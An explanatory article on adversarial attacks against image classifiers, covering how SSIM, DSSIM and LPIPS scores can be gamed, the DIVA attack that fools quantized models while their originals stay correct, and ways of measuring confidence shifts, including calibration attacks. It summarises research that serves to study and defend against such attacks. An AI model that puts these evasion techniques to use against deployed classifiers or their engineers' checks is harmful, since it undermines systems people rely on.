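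Some programs, including the video tool FFmpeg, include colour in the score by giving the brightness channel a weight of 0.8 and each of two colour channels a weight of 0.1. Large colour changes therefore still lower the score only slightly. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested other weights and found that scores matched human ratings best when both colour weights were −0.3. With negative weights, damage to the colour channels raises the score. This may help predict ratings of compressed video, but an attacker could exploit it directly.

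**Window.** FFmpeg uses an 8 × 8 window with equal weights and moves it four pixels at a time. Venkataramanan and colleagues found that equal weights matched human ratings slightly better than the standard bell-shaped ones. They recommend windows 15 to 20 pixels wide for general use, about half the width of a CIFAR-10 picture.

The treatment of edges also matters more on small pictures. The original software uses only windows that fit completely inside the image. On a 32 × 32 picture, that leaves 22 × 22 positions, or 47 per cent of the total, compared with 91 per cent on a 224 × 224 picture. Pixels near the edge appear in fewer windows and usually have little weight in them, so changes to those pixels affect the score less. Other programs extend the image with zeros or a mirror image of its edge, which produces different scores.

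The recommended SSIM procedure first shrinks any image whose shorter side is longer than 256 pixels. Venkataramanan and colleagues credit this step for the strong results of the two best programs in their comparison. Shrinking also reduces fine noise. For example, averaging 4 × 4 blocks of a 1,024 × 1,024 photograph lowers the variance of independent ±8 noise on a flat area from 64 to about 4, which raises SSIM there from 0.48 to 0.94. A regular checkerboard of +8 and −8 would disappear. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture stays at full size, so the same independent noise would score 0.48.

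Wang and colleagues called their SSIM constants "somewhat arbitrary" and found that changing them made little difference in their experiments. The choice matters more in areas with little texture. Reducing the factor 0.03 in C₂ to 0.01 lowers the SSIM of our noisy flat window from 0.48 to 0.09. When Baker and colleagues made the same change for a pair of rainfall maps, SSIM fell from 0.992 to 0.961. Under the first DSSIM formula, the maps' score would rise from 0.004 to 0.019, so they would no longer pass a limit of 0.007.

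The constants also have to match the range of the pixel values. Many programs store brightness as a number from 0 to 1, in which case the 255 in the formulas for C₁ and C₂ must become 1. If a researcher leaves it at 255, the constants are much larger than the other terms in the fractions, and the noisy flat window scores 0.99998.

A software package's default settings may not follow the 2004 method either. In scikit-image, a common Python library, Baker and colleagues had to turn on Gaussian weights and turn off the sample covariance setting to match that method. To reproduce an SSIM result, readers therefore need to know the software's name, version and settings, and the size and colour format of the images.

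### Formal criticisms

A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two images can't exceed the sum of the distances through a third. The quantity 1 − SSIM breaks this rule. In the brightening example, going from 120 to 135 gives a value of 0.0069, and going from 135 to 150 gives 0.0055. Going directly from 120 to 150 gives 0.0244, about twice the sum. With a limit of 0.007, each step would pass but the whole change would fail. A study of a multi-step attack must therefore compare the final image with the original, because limits on the separate steps do not limit the total.

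*On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index* (Brunet, Vrscay and Wang, 2012) gives a partial remedy. It shows that the square root of 1 − l satisfies the triangle inequality, as does the square root of 1 − cs, where cs is the product of the contrast and structure terms. The two smaller steps in the example then measure 0.083 and 0.074, which add up to 0.157, slightly more than the 0.156 for the direct change.

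SSIM is negative when the altered window is dark where the original is light. In an extreme example from *Understanding SSIM*, two fine black-and-white checkerboards, one the inverse of the other, score −0.9964, although both may look like the same even grey from a normal viewing distance. A less artificial example uses two copies of a photograph, with 6 grey levels added and subtracted in a checkerboard pattern in one copy and in the inverse pattern in the other. On a flat area, the formula gives about −0.10 for this pair, although *Understanding SSIM* describes the difference as having little or no visual impact.

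Negative SSIM scores are rare in practice, according to Venkataramanan and colleagues, but they cause problems in some formulas. An SSIM of −0.5 makes 1 / SSIM − 1 equal to −3, which would satisfy any upper limit. Variants such as MS-SSIM raise the terms to fractional powers, and a negative number raised to a fractional power is generally not a real number, so software may return an error code instead of a score.

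SSIM's brightness term compares a change with the overall brightness of the two windows, so small differences near black have a very large effect. A change of 2 grey levels from pure black is hard to see, but it lowers the term to 0.62, while the same change from pure white lowers it only to 0.99997. A limit on SSIM therefore pushes an attack away from dark areas, whether or not people would notice changes there.

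Wang and colleagues defended this term by pointing to Weber's law, which holds that the smallest change in brightness a person can notice is roughly proportional to the background brightness. *Understanding SSIM* objects that the law describes a spot of light against its own background and does not apply to comparing two separate images. The objection seems sound for large uniform areas, but the paper's evidence about visibility is limited, consisting mainly of the analysts' own observations on one calibrated monitor, with no group of independent viewers.

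**The link with squared error.** If two windows have the same mean brightness, the formula reduces to

1 − SSIM = MSE / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂),

where MSE is the error within the window. In such windows, SSIM is therefore a measure of squared error divided by local contrast. *Understanding SSIM* cites an analysis by Dosselmann and Yang, who removed the constants from SSIM and compared it with MSE calculated in the same windows. They found that one measure accounted for between 93 and 100 per cent of the variation in the other. *Understanding SSIM* argues that this casts doubt on SSIM as a model of perception, because MSE is not such a model.

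Despite this equation, SSIM and the L2 distance are not interchangeable. The two noisy windows in the earlier table have the same MSE, but their SSIM scores are 0.48 and 0.988 because SSIM divides by local contrast, which an L2 distance for the whole image does not do.

The main reply to these criticisms is that SSIM usually predicts human ratings better than mean squared error (MSE) does. It did so in the original test on compressed photographs, and Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2011) write that measures of this kind generally outperform MSE in experiments with human viewers. Wang and Bovik helped to design SSIM, and Bovik also took part in the 2021 comparison of software, so these judgements are not fully independent. *Understanding SSIM* accepts that SSIM often finds the differences people see, but cites a user study on computer graphics in which its results varied with the type of distortion.

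Both positions can be right, since a score can work well on average and still fail on particular patterns. These failures matter more for attacks than for compression, because optimising an adversarial image under an SSIM limit will tend to find them, while compression does not involve searching for them. Good agreement with human judgements on ordinary distortions is therefore only weak evidence that an adversarial example with a high SSIM looks unchanged.

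### How LPIPS works

LPIPS stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it on the observation that networks trained to classify photographs also develop internal representations that match human judgements of similarity quite well. The calculation has the following steps:

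1. Feed both images into the same trained network, such as AlexNet or VGG16.
2. Record the activations at several layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect AI-generated images, takes them from five layers of VGG16. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (one per channel) at every position.
3. Scale each list to length 1, so that only the relative sizes of its numbers matter.
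4. Subtract the list for one image from the list for the other at the same position.
5. Multiply each difference by a learned weight for its channel.
6. Square the results and add them up across the channels.
7. Average over all positions in the layer, then add the averages from all the layers.

The survey *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) writes this as

D = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (F̂ₗ − F̂₀ₗ)‖².

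Here l is the layer, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of its grid, and wₗ is its list of weights. F̂ₗ and F̂₀ₗ are the scaled lists for the two images at one position. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel, and the inner sum runs over all positions.

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, with activations of 3 and 4 for the original image and 4 and 3 for the altered one. Scaling each pair to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the weighted differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so the layer contributes 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If the altered image had produced activations of 6 and 8, scaling would have given (0.6, 0.8) again and the layer would have contributed 0.

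LPIPS uses squared differences between activations instead of pixels. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes it as a weighted mean squared error between normalised feature maps. Each activation depends on an area of the image, so LPIPS can respond to edges and textures, which span multiple pixels.

The weights are learned from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues distorted patches of 64 × 64 pixels in two ways each and asked people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 judgements and used part of them for training. As their conference poster outlines, a small additional network receives the two LPIPS distances for a pair of distorted patches and predicts which one people chose. Training adjusts the weights to make these predictions more accurate.

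On this dataset, the network activations matched human choices much better than SSIM or pixel distances did, even before Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights. Networks trained without human labels also did well, while an untrained network with random parameters did much worse. The match therefore seems to depend on what a network learns, not just on its architecture.

The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping, compression and the typical flaws of image-generating networks, but no adversarial examples. In the main task, people also judged only which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. Those judgements can be used to train a score to rank changes, but they don't show at what value a change becomes visible. Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test that was more relevant to visibility, in which people saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second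 apart, and said whether they were the same. The researchers used the answers to check whether a measure could rank pairs by how easily people confused them, so the test did not establish a general LPIPS limit for imperceptible changes.

LPIPS values from different networks, such as AlexNet and VGG16, are not interchangeable because the networks have different layers and learned weights. A perturbation that fools an image classifier may also disturb the activations of the network LPIPS uses, so the LPIPS distance could be large for a change that people barely notice. An attacker who has a copy of the LPIPS network can also calculate its gradients and look for visible changes that keep the distance small.

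## One attack scored on every measure

In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) measured success, confidence, DSSIM and one kind of effort an attack takes, all in a single experiment. Their attack, DIVA (differential evasive attack), tries to make a compressed image classifier, such as one running on a phone, give a wrong label while the full-size model it was made from still gives the right one.

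The second aim is to avoid detection. A company may need thousands of compressed versions of one model to suit different phones and cameras. Hao and colleagues argue that engineers therefore usually check inputs only against the original model. If the original classifies an altered photograph correctly, the engineers may not suspect an attack.

### The models and the images

The main experiment uses quantization, which stores a model's numbers in a shorter format, here 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization reduces accuracy only slightly on average. The original ResNet50 classified 72.1 per cent of photographs correctly and the quantized version 70.1 per cent. But of about 30,000 photographs, the quantized model misclassified 1,510 that the original got right, and correctly classified 925 that the original got wrong.

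Those 1,510 photographs satisfy both of DIVA's aims without any attack. Hao and colleagues kept such cases out of the success rate by selecting 3,000 ImageNet photographs, about three per label, that all the relevant models classified correctly. The results therefore describe photographs that are fairly easy for these models to classify, not ImageNet as a whole.

The targets were quantized versions of three network designs: ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121. The baseline was PGD aimed at the quantized model alone. Both attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255, took up to 20 steps of 1/255, and started from the unaltered photograph instead of a random point.

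PGD increases the compressed model's loss. DIVA follows the same step-by-step procedure but maximises

p_orig(y) − c · p_comp(y),

where y is the true label and the two terms are the original and compressed models' confidence in y on the altered image. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the compressed model, and its default value is 1.

### Definitions for two models

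An attack counts as a top-1 success here if, on the altered image, the original model still ranks the true label first and the compressed model ranks a wrong label first.

In DIVA, top-5 success means that the compressed model's top prediction is not among the original model's top five. The ordinary definition requires the true label to drop out of the attacked model's top five. Suppose that after an attack on a photograph of a robin, the original model's top five are robin, goldfinch, crane, lion and cicada, while the compressed model ranks pineapple first and robin second. The attack succeeds under DIVA's definition because pineapple is not in the original's top five, but it fails under the ordinary one because robin is still in the compressed model's top five. If the compressed model instead ranks goldfinch first and robin tenth, the attack succeeds under the ordinary definition but fails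 under DIVA's.

DIVA's top-5 condition doesn't include the true label. On its own, it would count an attack as successful when the compressed model is right and the true label has fallen out of the original model's top five. Hao and colleagues' general definition of a successful attack excludes such cases by requiring the original model to stay correct.

The confidence delta is the original model's confidence in the true label minus the compressed model's, both on the altered image. If the true label is pineapple, and the original model gives it 80 per cent and the compressed model 20 per cent, the delta is 60 percentage points.

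Evasion cost is the drop in an attack's success rate on the compressed model that comes from also trying not to fool the original. Hao and colleagues calculate it by subtracting DIVA's success rate from PGD's, counting an attack as successful if it fools the compressed model, whether or not it also fools the original.

### Results with full access

The table gives the results when the attacker has full access to both models. Each range covers the three network designs.

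| Measure | PGD | DIVA |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 success | 30.2–50.9% | 92.3–97% |
| Average confidence delta | 18.6–25 points | 56.6–72.4 points |
| DSSIM of every altered image | Below 0.0092 | Below 0.0092 |
| Success on the compressed model alone | 98.4–98.7% | 95.1–97.0% |

DIVA's top-5 success rate was also 2.6 to 4.2 times PGD's.

On ResNet50, PGD fooled the compressed model on 98.7 per cent of the photographs, but its top-1 rate was only 40.8 per cent because it also fooled the original model on most of them. DIVA fooled the compressed model slightly less often, on 97.0 per cent, but the original still classified nearly all of those photographs correctly. DIVA's advantage therefore comes entirely from keeping the original's predictions correct, which PGD isn't designed to do.

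Running PGD for longer would probably not have closed the gap, because its top-1 rate on ResNet50 stopped rising at step 7, while DIVA's reached 96.9 per cent at step 11. Averaged over the three designs, PGD scored 40.6 per cent. Two other attacks that ignore the original model scored lower, with 39.4 per cent for a version of PGD with momentum and 25.5 per cent for an L-infinity version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

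### Reading the confidence delta

One of Hao and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a pineapple. Before the attack, the original model labels it a pineapple with 100.0 per cent confidence and the compressed model does so with 98.5 per cent, a delta of 1.5 points. After the attack, the original model still labels it a pineapple, with 76.1 per cent confidence, but the compressed model labels it a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79.2 per cent.

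The paper doesn't give the compressed model's remaining confidence in pineapple, but it can be at most 20.8 per cent because the model assigns 79.2 per cent to cairn. The delta is therefore between 55.3 points (76.1 − 20.8) and 76.1 points.

The attack also cut the original model's confidence in pineapple by 23.9 points, a drop that the delta includes but doesn't show separately.

The gap in confidence between two models is a poor measure of how much an attack changed either model's confidence. If an attack lowers confidence in the true label from 99 to 1 per cent in both models, the delta is zero. PGD's average delta of 18.6 to 25 points can therefore accompany a very large loss of confidence in both models. The delta also includes the gap that existed before the attack, which averaged 7.9 points here, so PGD added roughly 11 to 17 points and DIVA 49 to 65.

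The delta also doesn't always track top-1 success. Suppose the original model gives robin 95 per cent, and the compressed model gives robin 40 and its second label 35. The delta is 55 points, but the attack fails because both models still rank robin first. If the original instead ranks robin first with only 30 per cent, and the compressed model gives robin 35 and goldfinch 40, the attack succeeds because goldfinch now ranks first, even though the delta is −5 points.

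With c = 1, DIVA maximises exactly the confidence delta. A high delta therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but adds little independent evidence that DIVA is better than PGD, which maximises something else. Hao and colleagues say the larger delta explains DIVA's higher success rates, but it is closer to a second description of the same result, since both follow from what the attack was built to do. The top-1 rate is a somewhat more independent test, because a larger delta doesn't guarantee that the compressed model's top prediction will change.

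### When the attacker has less access

An attacker can probably get hold of a phone more easily than a company's server. Hao and colleagues therefore tested a "semi-blackbox" version, in which the attacker has the compressed model but not the original. The attacker trains a full-precision substitute to imitate the compressed model, using 12,811 photographs from outside the main dataset, then runs DIVA on the substitute and the compressed model together. Top-1 success, scored against the real original, was 71.1 to 96.2 per cent.

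In the fully black-box version, the attacker has neither model's parameters and has to build substitutes for both. Top-1 success fell to 30.3–77.2 per cent, still higher than PGD's, but top-5 success was 17.6–21 per cent, lower than PGD's.

On the network design where the black-box attack had a 77.2 per cent top-1 success rate, its top-5 success rate was at most 21 per cent. So on at least 56 per cent of the photographs, the compressed model gave a wrong label that was still among the original model's top five. Many of these errors were probably swaps between labels that both models already scored highly.

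### Whether the changes are visible

Hao and colleagues conclude from the DSSIM scores that both attacks are imperceptible to humans. They didn't test this with human viewers, and they don't explain why a score below 0.0092 should mean that nobody can see the change. They also describe a budget of 8/255 as generally imperceptible, but this limit on how much each pixel value can change doesn't show whether people can see the changes in these photographs.

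Hao and colleagues name the dssim program on their code page but give no version number. The program's score is 1 / SSIM − 1, so 0.0092, taken at face value, corresponds to an SSIM of about 0.991. With standard SSIM, an attack that can change pixels by up to 8 grey levels would probably score above 0.0092 on many photographs with plain backgrounds, so the uniformly low scores may depend on how the program shrinks images and combines local scores.

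The program's image rankings agree fairly well with human ratings. According to its documentation on docs.rs, version 3.2 had an absolute rank correlation of 0.87 with the ratings in TID2013, a public collection of distorted images, and 0.94 for the noise distortions. As with LPIPS, though, these correlations don't show when a change becomes visible.

A single upper limit for all the images also can't show whether DIVA altered them more than PGD did. Sparing the original model might reduce image quality, and finding out would require each attack's average DSSIM or, better, the difference in DSSIM between the two attacks on each photograph.

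### What evasion cost includes

DIVA's evasion cost was 1.7 points (51 fewer successes on 3,000 photographs) on both ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and 3.6 points (108 fewer) on MobileNet. Sampling error would not easily explain these differences. Hao and colleagues reasonably describe them as small, but their size depends on c. Raising c to 10 reduced the evasion cost to between 0.7 and 1.1 points, but average top-1 success also fell because the attack fooled the original model more often.

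Evasion cost also leaves out most of what an attacker needs. Computing time seems to matter little here, since both attacks took about one second per step. Access is probably the bigger obstacle, because full-access DIVA needs the original model's parameters and PGD needs only the compressed model's. An attacker who uses a substitute for the original model has to train it and accept a lower success rate, and the 1.7 to 3.6 points don't account for the training or the lower success rate.

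### Other models and a defence

Hao and colleagues also tested pruning, which shrinks a model by setting its least important weights to zero. DIVA's top-1 and top-5 success rates were all at least 97.8 per cent, but PGD's top-1 rate was much closer to DIVA's than with quantization. On unaltered photographs, the pruned models differed from their originals more than the quantized models had, with a confidence delta of 10 to 36.1 points. PGD could therefore more often fool the pruned model without also fooling the original. DIVA's delta after the attack was only 8.3 to 16 points higher than PGD's.

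A smaller experiment used a face-recognition model that chooses among 150 public figures. The original model was 99.4 per cent accurate and the quantized version 99.0 per cent, yet DIVA achieved 98 per cent top-1 success on 450 photographs that both had classified correctly. In one example, the quantized model identifies Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7 per cent confidence, while the original still has 93.4 per cent confidence in the correct name. By the same reasoning as for the pineapple, the delta is between 89.1 and 93.4 points. Top-5 success was lower than on ImageNet, probably because the model has far fewer names to choose from than ImageNet has labels.

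Hao and colleagues then tried robust training, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples. Against a robustly trained ResNet50 and its quantized version, top-1 success was 10.5 per cent for PGD and 12.8 per cent for DIVA with c = 5. DIVA's rate rose to about 20.6 per cent with c = 1.5, the best value they found.

These low rates could easily make the defence look better than it was. Under attack, the quantized model's accuracy was only 22.63 per cent with PGD and 21.77 per cent with DIVA at c = 5. On most of the photographs it got wrong, the original model was wrong too, so they didn't count as successes. Robust training made the attack harder to hide without making the quantized model reliable. A study that uses a two-model success rate therefore also needs to report each model's accuracy.

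### Later work on compressed models

Later studies mostly support the idea that ordinary strong attacks affect a model and its quantized version alike. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested small networks that classify imagined movements from brain signals. They divided the accuracy lost to examples built on another model by the accuracy lost to examples built on the target itself, so a ratio of 1 means both sets of examples work equally well. For PGD on their main network, the ratio was 0.994 when examples built on the full-precision model were used against the 8-bit one, and 0.997 in the other direction. With half the weights pruned, it was 0.963 and 0.928. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that PGD fails to fool the original model more often after pruning than after quantization, although these totals don't show whether the same inputs fooled both models.

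Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They built PGD examples within 8/255 on a substitute model and tested them on two versions of the target. Accuracy fell from 85.3 to 38.0 per cent on the 8-bit version and from 84.8 to 40.2 per cent on the full-precision one. Inputs that make two versions of a model disagree can be much rarer than Hao and colleagues' PGD results suggest. *DiffGAN* (2024) cites an experiment by Tian and colleagues on handwritten digits, in which only 18 of 10,000 ordinary adversarial examples did so.

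An attack that makes very small changes can fool a full-precision model but not its quantized version, the reverse of what DIVA aims for. In *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024), DeepFool reduced a full-precision CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 6.6 per cent, but the 8-bit version's accuracy on the same examples was 78.4 per cent. DeepFool's changes are so small that rounding the pixel values, or a slight shift in the boundary between two labels, can cancel their effect. The attack's budget also affects the comparison. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that quantized models resisted PGD slightly better than full-precision ones at moderate budgets, but all of them failed at larger ones.

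*Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) reports that quantization makes adversarial examples transfer less well between models with the same architecture, but better between models with different architectures. Compression also changes how language models behave. Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024), in *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, compared BERT-large with five compressed versions and found that they differed in both their ordinary errors and their vulnerability to attack.

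Costa and Pinto also show that a compressed model can look more robust than it is. When they ran an L-infinity version of Square Attack directly on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy stayed at 82.3 per cent. When they built the examples on the full-precision model and transferred them to the 8-bit model, accuracy fell to 29.9 per cent. Square Attack searches by trying small changes to an image, and quantization can hide the effect of those changes.

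In *Spear* (2024), Yu, Chen and colleagues presented another attack with DIVA's two aims, using a trained network to generate the changes. On two image classifiers, compressed models were about as accurate under Spear as under older attacks, or less accurate, while the effect on the original models was "trivial". Yu and colleagues report each model's accuracy separately, which only partly determines DIVA's top-1 measure. If an original model is right on 90 per cent of altered images and its compressed version on 20 per cent, the compressed version alone could be wrong on anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent of them.

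They also attacked object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. At the larger of two budgets, the average precision of an 8-bit Mask R-CNN detector was 35.6 under PGD and 33.1 under Spear. The table of detection results shows that Spear did more damage than PGD to the compressed models, but it has no Spear scores for the original detectors, so it doesn't show that Spear left them unharmed.

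## Experiments on confidence

An attack can greatly change a model's confidence without changing its top label. This matters when a person or program acts on the confidence as well as the label, for example by checking every answer with confidence below 80 per cent.

### Four ways to measure a shift

Studies use at least four quantities:

- The drop in the true label's probability is its value on the original image minus its value on the altered one.
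- The confidence in the wrong label is the probability of the label that ranks first after a successful attack.
- The top-two margin is the highest probability on the altered image minus the second highest.
- The gap between two models compares their confidence in one label on the same image, as in Hao and colleagues' DIVA experiment.

Two invented attacks show how differently these can come out.

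| | Narrow flip | Large drop |
|---|---|---|
| True label before the attack | 55% | 99% |
| True label after the attack | 46% | 52% |
| Strongest rival after the attack | 48% | At most 48% |
| Drop in the true label's probability | 9 points | 47 points |
| Top-two margin after the attack | 2 points | At least 4 points |
| Top-1 success | Yes | No |

The narrow flip is the only top-1 success here, although the model's confidence is about as low after it as before. An "average confidence change" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study specifies which quantity it measures and whether the average includes failed attacks.

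### Why raw shifts do not compare across models

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the logits 2 for robin, 1 for goldfinch and 0 for lion. Softmax gives robin a probability of 0.67. A second classifier always produces logits three times as large, so it gives this photograph 6, 3 and 0. It ranks the labels in the same order as the first classifier on every image, and the same altered images fool both, but its confidence in robin is 0.95.

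If an attack swaps the first two logits, confidence in the class "robin" falls from 66.5 to 24.5 per cent in the first model and from 95.0 to 4.7 per cent in the second. The drops are 42 and 90 points, even though the two models are equally vulnerable.

Defensive distillation, an early defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, made a model much more confident without making it harder to fool. It divides the logits by a constant called the temperature during training and leaves out the division afterwards. Carlini and Wagner found that a temperature of 100 raised the summed absolute size of the logits from an average of 5.8 to 482. Almost all the probability then went to one label, and the gradients that several older attacks relied on usually rounded to zero. But the temperature had no visible effect on how much their own attack had to change an image (the correlation was −0.05).

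A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of its answers with 80 per cent confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all the logits by one fitted number. This changes the size of almost every confidence shift without changing the predicted labels. Calibrating two models on the same data makes their shifts easier to compare, but models calibrated on ordinary images may not be calibrated on attacked ones.

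Commercial systems also use different confidence scales. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested four cloud image-recognition services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They ignored labels below 50 per cent confidence from Amazon and Google, but set the cut-off at 10 per cent for Alibaba and Baidu, which give low scores to many of the labels they return.

### Saturation and logit margins

Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so softmax can output exactly 1 while the logits are still growing. With two labels and 32-bit floating-point numbers, this happens once one logit exceeds the other by about 17. Strengthening the attack beyond that point does not change the measured confidence.

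*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) shows a photograph of an arctic fox and three altered versions. A ResNet-50 labels all three altered versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their radio logits are roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. No image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52 for any label in this model, or above about 23 for radio.

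Confidence can also stay low while an attack gets stronger. If an attack raises the logits of two wrong labels together, softmax divides nearly all the probability between them. Logits of 20, 19.6 and 0 give a top confidence of 60 per cent, and so do logits of 200, 199.6 and 0.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested both effects by building 2,000 adversarial examples on one network, VGG-16, and trying them on ResNet-50 throughout the optimisation. In the ordinary version, confidence on VGG-16 reached 100 per cent almost at once, while the share of examples that also fooled ResNet-50 kept rising. In the version with two labels, that share rose while confidence stayed near 60 per cent. They set no limit on the size of the changes, so logits in the thousands may be unrealistic for an attack with a normal limit. But saturation doesn't depend on the missing limit. In a follow-up, *Not All Adversarial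 Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) found it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises distance.

Many attacks use the logit margin, the target label's logit minus the highest other logit. Carlini and Wagner compared the same margin formula with probabilities and with logits on MNIST digits. With randomly chosen targets, the probability version found an adversarial example in 44 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on how pixel values were kept within the valid range, while the logit version found one in every case.

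A logit margin is useful for tracking one attack on one model, but it doesn't make different models comparable. In the robin example, the margin triples from 1 to 3 when the logits triple. Ozbulak and colleagues also found very different logit distributions in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the same dataset.

### Average confidence in the one-pixel attack

An experiment by Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) shows how an average confidence can mislead. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, they changed a single pixel of each image, which could take any colour. They searched for the change with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and improves a population of candidates. The search needed only the model's output probabilities.

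"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" tested 500 images on each of three CIFAR-10 networks. The images came from a version of the test set that includes blurred, rotated and noisy copies. For each image, the attack tried to make the network choose each of the nine wrong labels, and an untargeted attack counted as successful if at least one attempt worked. The paper defines confidence as the probability the network gave the wrong label, averaged over successful attacks only. The baseline changed random pixels to random colours.

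| Network | Evolution: success | Evolution: mean confidence | Random: success | Random: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 79.40% | 49.70% | 87.73% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 75.02% | 41.72% | 75.83% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% | 15.57% | 59.90% |

On AllConv, random search fooled the network on fewer images than evolution did, but with higher mean confidence. This could happen even if evolution did at least as well on every image. Suppose evolution fooled the network on all the images that random search did, with the same confidence, and on another 19 per cent of images with an average confidence of about 58 per cent. Its overall mean would then be the reported 79.4 per cent. The harder images lower evolution's mean but not random search's, because random search failed on them and the mean includes only successful attacks.

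Other differences between the searches may also have contributed. Random search recorded the highest wrong-label probability from 100 tries per image, whereas evolution stopped once the target label passed 50 per cent. On VGG16 the order of the means is reversed, so averaging over successes doesn't always give the weaker attack the higher mean.

A fairer comparison would use only images where both attacks succeed. It would also report the drop in the true label's probability over all attempted images, including failures. That drop cannot be calculated from the mean confidence in the wrong label, which does not include the model's confidence before the attack.

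On 150 ImageNet images, Su and colleagues' attack fooled the network AlexNet 16.04 per cent of the time, with a mean confidence of only 22.91 per cent. The search lowered the true label's probability without promoting any particular wrong label, and it stopped once that probability fell below 5 per cent. The remaining probability could be spread over a thousand labels, so a low top confidence is unsurprising. The lower figure therefore does not show that AlexNet resists confident errors better than the CIFAR-10 networks do.

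### The Carlini–Wagner confidence setting

Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the user choose how large a lead the wrong label must have. Alongside the size of the change, it minimises

f(x′) = max(max{z(i) : i ≠ t} − z(t), −κ),

where t is the target label and z(i) is the logit of label i. The value falls as the target pulls ahead, and stops falling once its logit leads every other by κ (kappa). Setting κ to 0 asks for the narrowest possible win. Because softmax uses exponentials, a lead of κ makes the target e^κ times as probable as the runner-up, or about 148 times for κ = 5 and 485 million times for κ = 20. A confidence score would usually show 100 per cent for both κ = 20 and κ = 40.

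Carlini and Wagner introduced the confidence setting κ in 2016 partly to study transfer attacks. They trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data, built adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100 per cent. Against a model with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100 per cent at κ = 40. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it with high-confidence examples built on an undefended model.

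Later experiments found that a larger κ can increase distortion and make the attack fail more often. *TREND* (2020) reports that raising κ from 0 to 30 increased both transfer and the L2 and L-infinity distances. In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), transfer to a distilled MNIST model peaked at κ = 50. Beyond that, it fell for average and hard targets because the attack often failed even on the undefended model used to build the examples. The gain in transfer may also be much smaller on larger images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that a larger κ improved transfer only slightly and reduced the attack's success on the original model.

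Mao and colleagues' results on the four cloud services seem at first to contradict the case for logits. For each adversarial example, they calculated the gap between the top two labels on the attacker's own model, in both logits and softmax probabilities. Examples with a larger softmax gap were more likely to fool the services (p = 0.002), while the logit gap showed no clear relationship with success (p = 0.303).

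The difference probably comes from what each study compared. Ozbulak and colleagues followed attacks on one source model as they grew stronger, so the scale of the logits stayed fixed. Mao and colleagues pooled examples from many models and attack methods, where a logit gap of 10 could be large in one model and ordinary in another. Their result is also only an association. The L2 size of the change to the image correlated with the misclassification rate at above 0.8, so some of the apparent effect of confidence may come from larger changes.

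### Attacks that keep the label

Attacks that must leave the predicted label unchanged give the clearest evidence that confidence matters separately from the label, because their top-1 success rate is always zero.

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier on 1,000 scans and sends every answer below 80 per cent confidence to a doctor. The classifier is right on 900 scans. The clinic accepts 870 answers automatically, of which 20 are wrong, and sends the other 130 to the doctor, including 80 errors. An attacker then raises the confidence of 60 of those 80 errors above the threshold. The classifier is still right on 900 scans, but the clinic now accepts 930 answers, of which 80 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers rises from 2.3 to 8.6 per cent. If the attacker instead lowered the confidence of correct answers, the doctor would receive more scans than they have time to read.

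Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four attacks of this kind in *Calibration Attacks*. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs with 100 labels. The attacks used only the model's output probabilities. The model's accuracy was 88.1 per cent throughout.

| Attack | Effect on confidence | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.6% | 0.052 |
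| Underconfidence | Lowers it on every image | 46.5% | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | Raises it on every image | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it on right answers, raises it on wrong ones | 50.2% | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | Moves it towards a random value | 51.4% | 0.558 |

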